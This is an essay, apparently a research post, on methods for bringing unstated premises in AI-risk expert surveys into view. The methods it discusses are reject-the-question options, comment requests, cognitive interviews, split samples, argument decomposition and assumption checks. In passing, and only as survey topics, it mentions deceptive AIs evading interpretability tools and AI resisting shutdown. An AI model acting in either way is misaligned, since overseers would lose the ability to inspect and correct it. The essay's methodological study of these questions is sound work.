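| Powerful AI will probably exist by 2100 | Yes, for risk this century | Some do, but most skeptics in the 2023 exercise accepted it | People chosen because they disagreed about the risk |
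| AGI is at least as likely as not by 2045 | The urgency depends on it more than the danger does | Many AI researchers did in 2023 | Partly from selection for the summit, partly from recent progress |
| Advanced AI systems will have goals of their own | Yes, for the usual argument about AI taking power | Yes, including many of Field's experts | Unclear |

The premise about goals is the most worrying of the three, because the usual argument requires it and people who understand the argument reject it. The best evidence for it comes from how developers train AI systems, and that evidence would be just as strong if half of the 100 researchers disagreed.

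## Methods for bringing shared premises into view

A premise that everyone shares is much easier to examine once somebody has turned it into a question. Survey researchers, military planners and intelligence agencies have all developed ways to do this. Several work well when the premise is part of a question's wording, like the takeoff premise in item 4 of the invented survey. Fewer help with a premise that nobody thought to ask about, like the one about goals.

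### Answers that reject the question

The simplest remedy for a premise in a question's wording is to let people deny it. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers tried this in the PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views in 2009 and 2020. Most questions named a few positions, such as theism and atheism. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a planning document, lists the other answers available in 2009, which included that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, and that the respondent was undecided. The 2020 survey kept these options.

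*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, completed the 2020 survey. Few of them rejected the questions. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that when asked whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy, 5% said the question was too unclear to answer and another 4% said there was no fact of the matter. For the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, the figures were 8% and 3%, while 40% were undecided. Another blog post, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), notes that philosophers seldom chose "no fact of the matter", though its author did not see any question where that answer got no votes.

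Philosophers may mostly be happy with their questions, but people seem readier to deny a premise when the listed answers include that denial. One question asked what explains cosmological fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life would be impossible if the laws of physics were slightly different. The question presupposes that there is fine-tuning to explain, but "no fine-tuning" was one of the listed answers, and 22% chose it. Another question asked which argument for theism is strongest, without listing "none" as an answer. Only 32 people, about 3%, wrote that in, although two thirds of the philosophers surveyed were atheists. An atheist can think that one bad argument is stronger than another, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, Bourget and Chalmers admit in *Editors' thoughts* that some respondents didn't notice they could write in an alternative.

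Analysts can also obscure a respondent's denial of a premise by grouping it with other answers. The main tables of the PhilPapers results put everyone who rejected a question under "other", together with people who were undecided. "Other" came to 53% for Sleeping Beauty, and a reader can't tell from the table that most of these people hadn't made up their minds. One PhilPapers measure comparing 2009 with 2020 counts all these answers as neutral. A philosopher who thinks a question has no answer therefore has the same effect on the score as one who can't choose between two answers.

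The takeoff item could offer these choices:

> In what year will takeoff begin?
> - Year: ____
> - There will be no takeoff
> - The question is too unclear to answer
> - I don't know

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 30 of the 100 researchers privately doubt there will be a takeoff. All 30 gave a year in response to the original item. With the new options, perhaps 20 choose "no takeoff" and 10 choose "too unclear". The authors should report these separately, because the first group understands the premise and denies it, while the second may only want a definition. If all 100 still give a year, this is much better evidence that they share the premise, because each could easily have rejected it.

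The new choices only cover takeoff, so a researcher who doubts that AI systems will have goals still has nowhere to express that doubt.

### Asking people to flag false assumptions

An open request for objections could catch assumptions survey authors don't know they have made. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, posted on July 30, 2026, asked readers to say whether any questions were ambiguous or embedded false assumptions. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) had made the same request six weeks earlier, when CaML ran its first poll.

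The second poll drew over 100 comments. CaML didn't count how many flagged a false assumption, but did report that people interpreted "suffering", "post-AGI", "consciousness" and "neglected" in different ways. Most of the objections under the poll reflect such differences in interpretation. One statement said that if animals still exist after AGI, "animal suffering will not persist". CaML meant a very large reduction, but several people took it to mean that suffering would fall to zero, which they thought would require getting rid of animals altogether. Another commenter, who declined to vote, could see AGI as already here or as never arriving, depending on the definition.

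At least one objection went further and challenged an assumption shared by both sides. A statement in the poll concerned whether most current evidence of misaligned AI is really role-playing, which CaML defined as behavior that comes from acting out a persona or misunderstanding a task, "rather than from stable goals that would persist across contexts". A commenter called the question meaningless, arguing that language models have no separate modes for playing a role and being serious. On that view, people who agree with the statement and people who disagree with it both wrongly assume that a model could have stable goals behind its roles. This assumption is very close to the premise about goals that the invented survey missed.

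The commenter may be wrong, and someone replied that humans may not have separate modes either. But the request brought up an assumption that no pattern of votes could have revealed. It did so because one reader happened not to share it. Readers who share an assumption seldom notice it, and those who notice may not bother to comment. From the votes, CaML couldn't tell whether people who chose the middle of the scale were neutral or unsure, and someone who chose it because they rejected the question would look the same.

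### Interviews about what a question means

In a cognitive interview, researchers test a draft survey question by asking a participant to think aloud while answering it. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions such as "What did 'takeoff' mean to you?" or "Did you have to assume anything to answer?" After several interviews, the researchers revise the question and test it again. AI Impacts used a version of this method for its survey of AI researchers.

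The survey methodologists Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair compared cognitive interviews with other ways of testing questions in "Survey Pretesting: Do Different Methods Produce Different Results?" (1994). They tested a single questionnaire several times with each of four methods. Conventional trial runs mostly found problems for the interviewers, such as questions that were awkward to read out. Cognitive interviews and panels of experts, who just read and discussed the questionnaire, were better at finding problems that would distort the results, and the panels found more problems on average. This is decent evidence that interviews reveal misunderstandings, but the study didn't test whether they reveal premises that everybody understands and accepts, which are harder to find.

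Open interviews give people more room to reject the question. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts what the first human-level AI would look like, defining it as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a human. Participants often called this a bad definition, or said a different question was more interesting and answered that one instead. On a form, most of them would probably have had to answer the original question.

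Many also objected that AI doesn't improve at every task at the same rate. Richard Ngo pointed out that AI was very good at short tasks and much worse at long ones. He said that AI systems would have published theoretical physics papers before any could work alone for a month. Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labor would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. These answers cast doubt on a premise of the original question, that "human-level" is a recognizable stage in AI's development. The interviewer gradually changed the questions in response to such feedback, which makes the later interviews better but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

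In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom didn't work on safety. Gates asked when they expected AI that could do the work of a scientist or a chief executive, then presented arguments that such systems might not do what their designers intended and might resist being shut down. Researchers could object to each step before hearing the next. Some replied at the first step that AI of this kind would never exist. If Gates had asked only how dangerous such AI would be, these researchers would have had to accept a premise they rejected or end the conversation.

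Interviews are therefore useful for finding premises in a question's wording, and sometimes ones that nobody had thought to ask about, but they are poor at showing how many people hold a premise. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that participants it doesn't count as holding a view may not have discussed the subject at all. Four participants thought a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes beyond human level within months or less, was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The other twelve might have agreed with either side or rejected the idea. An interviewer and a participant who both assume that AI systems will have goals can also talk for an hour without mentioning that assumption.

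### Giving half the sample a plainer question

Interviews can suggest that a word is causing problems, and a split sample can measure how much it affects answers. Researchers write two versions of a question, randomly assign each respondent to one and compare the answers. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the wording.

In a famous example, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith compared the results in "That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter" (1987). In the mid-1980s, only about a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on welfare, but more than 60% said so about assistance to the poor. The phrases aren't synonyms, since welfare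 is only one way of helping poor people, but few politicians would have guessed that the wording mattered so much.

For the takeoff item, 50 of the researchers could get the original wording. The other 50 could get this:

> Will AI ever go from roughly human ability to far beyond it? If so, in what year will that begin?

Suppose 15 of the 50 people in the second group answer "no". Everyone in the first group gave a year, so the original wording hid the doubts of about 30% of the sample. With a group this small, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

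The second version differs from the first in two ways, however. It avoids the word "takeoff", and it lets people say no. To find out which of these made the difference, the authors would need four versions:

| | No way to answer "never" | "Never" is an option |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about "takeoff" | 25 people | 25 people |
| Asks in plain words | 25 people | 25 people |

If researchers choose "never" equally often in both versions that allow it, the missing option, not the word, probably skewed the answers. But with 25 people per version, the margin of error grows to about 18 points, so only a very large difference would be convincing. A survey the size of AI Impacts' is large enough for four versions.

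A split sample can also support the view that people really do share a premise. If all 50 people who get the plain version say yes, and they are a random sample of a large field, then probably no more than about 6% of the field would say no. (If the true share were 6%, the chance of finding nobody among 50 would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%.)

The method can detect only what differs between the versions. The plain wording above still assumes that AI's ability lies on a single scale, with human ability somewhere along it. Both groups would have to accept that assumption to answer, so comparing their answers wouldn't show whether anyone doubts it.

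### Writing out the argument

Another method starts from the argument instead of the survey. A researcher writes down the conclusion and every premise it seems to need, then asks people how likely each premise is and how likely the conclusion would be if that premise were false. The second answer is the important one for a shared premise because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, someone can be almost certain of a premise and still have an estimate that would fall sharply without it.

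Asking about them directly is the best way to recover premises that survey authors dropped because everyone would agree with them, since it doesn't depend on disagreement. Bourget and Chalmers asked which of ten groups include some conscious members, and listed adult humans alongside fish, worms and current AI systems. Of nearly 1,100 philosophers, 95% accepted that some adult humans are conscious and only two rejected it. The question would have been silly on its own, but as one item in a list it took little space and recorded the agreement.

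Applied to takeoff, the method shows that "suppose there is no takeoff" can mean very different things. AI might stall at around human ability. Or it might end up far beyond human ability, but so gradually that nobody could point to a distinct period when it happened. Suppose the authors ask Priya and Tom about each possibility:

| | Priya's chance of disaster | Tom's chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
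| Present estimate | 45% | 9% |
| If AI stalls at around human ability | 2% | 1% |
| If AI goes far beyond human ability, but gradually | 40% | 8% |

Both of them would worry far less if AI stalled, but only slightly less if it improved gradually. Their worry therefore depends mostly on how capable AI becomes and very little on whether there is a takeoff. A survey that asked when the takeoff would happen would be asking about the less important part of the premise.

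People find such questions hard, and the way an argument is divided up affects the numbers they give. In "Support Theory" (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed this by asking Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

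A chain of premises can produce the opposite error. If someone is really 95% sure of each of six premises but modestly writes 80% every time, the product falls from 74% to 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It is a good reason not to trust the final product too much, but it matters less for identifying which premises a person relies on, because modesty can't easily explain a drop from 40% to 2%.

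A list of premises can be incomplete. A respondent who thinks about Carlsmith's first premise mainly as a question of cost and computing power might give it a high probability without noticing that it also includes a claim about goals. Splitting the premise in two would help, but someone would first have to notice that it contains both claims.

### How planners and intelligence analysts look for assumptions

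RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the US military, developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Many of the army's plans had assumed a war with the Soviet Union in Europe. James Dewar and his colleagues describe the method in "Assumption-Based Planning" (1993). Planners work through five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including unstated ones.
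2. Pick out those that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail.
3. Choose signposts, events that would warn that an assumption was failing.
4. Find actions that would help keep the assumption true.
5. Find actions that would prepare for its failure.

The first step, identifying the shared premises, is the hardest. One practical method is to go through the actions in a plan and ask what each is for. Suppose an AI company plans to test every new system for dangerous behavior before releasing it. That makes sense if dangerous behavior will show up in tests and if little can go wrong before release. The plan may state neither assumption, and the company's staff may never have discussed them. Asking what the testing is for can reveal both, even if everyone in the company would have agreed with them.

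Intelligence agencies use a similar exercise, the key assumptions check. "A Tradecraft Primer", which the US government published in 2009, tells analysts to write down their current view and all the premises, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to be valid. They then ask why each premise must be true and what might make it fail. The primer's example is the search for the sniper who killed ten people in the Washington area in October 2002. Investigators and commentators widely assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were a Black man and a Black teenage boy in a blue car. The example is persuasive, but it was written with hindsight, and an analyst during the search would also have listed many assumptions that were true.

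In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that analysts had shared a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active programs to build weapons of mass destruction, and that their managers hadn't used the existing procedures for challenging assumptions. It is unclear how well such procedures work. "Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community" (RAND, 2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to evaluate them. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. That's encouraging, but analysts who choose to use them may already be more open-minded, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make their conclusions more accurate.

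"Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy" (2018), by David Mandel and two colleagues, reports a more rigorous test of a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every explanation they can think of. Analysts who had just been trained in the technique made slightly less accurate judgments than untrained analysts from the same group. In "Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence" (2018), Welton Chang and three colleagues, including Mandel, argue that such techniques can also leave people with too little confidence when they are meant to reduce overconfidence, and that different teams may use them so differently that their conclusions become less consistent.

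Neither paper tested whether a key assumptions check brings unstated premises to light, a more modest aim than improving forecasts. The exercise is still worth trying, because it takes little effort and is one of the few methods aimed at premises nobody thought to ask about. If the 100 researchers had to explain why permanently losing control of AI was a realistic danger, somebody might well write down "because the systems will want things". But a team that draws up its own list will tend to leave out what it finds too obvious to mention, so the finished list may be incomplete. A premise that the team discussed and kept may also be unsound.

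### Readers and writers from outside

Outsiders can improve a survey by writing its questions as well as answering them. Longino's case for outside criticism applies to surveys too.

New respondents can show that a premise is less widely shared than it seemed. Most EA Forum voters in CaML's second survey expected deceptive AIs to evade the tools for studying their inner workings, but the panel of researchers was much more evenly split. One panelist thought this would happen only if developers trained the systems in ways that strongly pressured them to hide, or gave them great influence over how their successors were trained. The two groups also leaned in opposite directions on whether work on risks of extreme suffering does more good, at the margin, than work on existential risk. These groups are intellectually close and read many of the same authors, so people with less in common would presumably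 disagree about more.

Survey respondents can only answer the questions they get. The PhilPapers editors wanted questions that at least half of the philosophers would recognize, and couldn't find enough outside the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking universities. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers from other traditions often felt alienated by the result, and that they could have relaxed the rule. When they asked which philosophical methods were most useful, they left some off the list because they expected few people to choose them, and others to avoid seeming to rate whole traditions. Phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it, was the most common addition. 24 people wrote it in, and more would probably have chosen it from a list. Inviting philosophers from other traditions to take the survey didn't make up for having few of them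 write it.

The drawback is that outsiders may misread the terms, and even insiders do. One of CaML's statements was about "values alignment", meaning giving AI particular values as opposed to properties such as accepting correction. One reader thought it asked whether aligned AI would turn out better than unaligned AI. Another changed an answer considerably after an explanation in the comments. If this happens with regular readers of the EA Forum, a survey of the general public might find widespread apparent rejection of premises that respondents had misunderstood.

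People can answer survey questions much more accurately when interviewers explain the terms. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad tested this in "Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?" (1997) by asking people about invented situations, so that the correct answers were known. Some cases were tricky, such as whether buying a floor lamp counts as buying furniture. People got 28% of the tricky cases right when interviewers had to read the questions exactly as written, and 87% when interviewers could explain what the words meant.

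When an insider explains an AI term to an outsider, the explanation may contain the premise. An insider who defines takeoff as "when AI goes from human level to far beyond it" has explained the word and also suggested that this will happen. It would be safer to ask outsiders to restate the premise in their own words before they judge it. Researchers can then count the people who understood the premise and rejected it separately from those who rejected something else.

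### A premise that lost its hold

For years, most people in AI safety assumed that deliberately slowing down AI was hopeless or not worth discussing, and few questioned this. They concentrated on making AI safe before somebody built it. In her December 2022 essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI", Katja Grace argued that people who feared AI might kill everyone had given remarkably little thought to building it more slowly, and she went through the usual reasons for dismissing the idea.

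Opinion changed quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and thousands of people signed it. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* began that month. When the interviewer asked about the movement's mistakes, two common answers were that it had ignored policy as a route to safety and that it was now calling for an unhelpful pause. People now disagreed about a subject that had seemed settled, and a survey could have measured the division.

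The old assumption that an AI slowdown could be dismissed was never quite unanimous. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up some dangerous technologies. The assumption may also have been more reasonable before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since governments and the public had shown little interest in AI risk until then. ChatGPT's release probably did more to change people's minds than Grace's essay did. Even so, hardly anyone in the field criticized the reasons for dismissing a slowdown, though they were open to criticism for years.

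Looking back at the premises a field once shared can suggest where to look for them now. People who work on a problem may be especially slow to question assumptions about which solutions are possible, because their own plans depend on those assumptions. But the history of a field includes only the premises that somebody eventually questioned, so we can't use it to determine how many are left.

### Someone has to think of it first

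Survey designers need to suspect a premise before they can offer an answer that denies it, reword it, or ask what would follow if it were false. Interviews and open comments give more people a chance to notice the premise, but one of them still has to notice it. Asking whether anything is missing helps less than one might hope.

In "Fault Trees" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and asked how often each was to blame. People attributed about 8% of failures to the last category, "all other problems". The researchers then showed a new group the same diagram with three of the main branches removed. "All other problems" now included the removed causes, so its share should have risen to about 47%, based on the first group's estimates, but it rose only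 to 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing, although they knew that the omitted causes could keep a car from starting.
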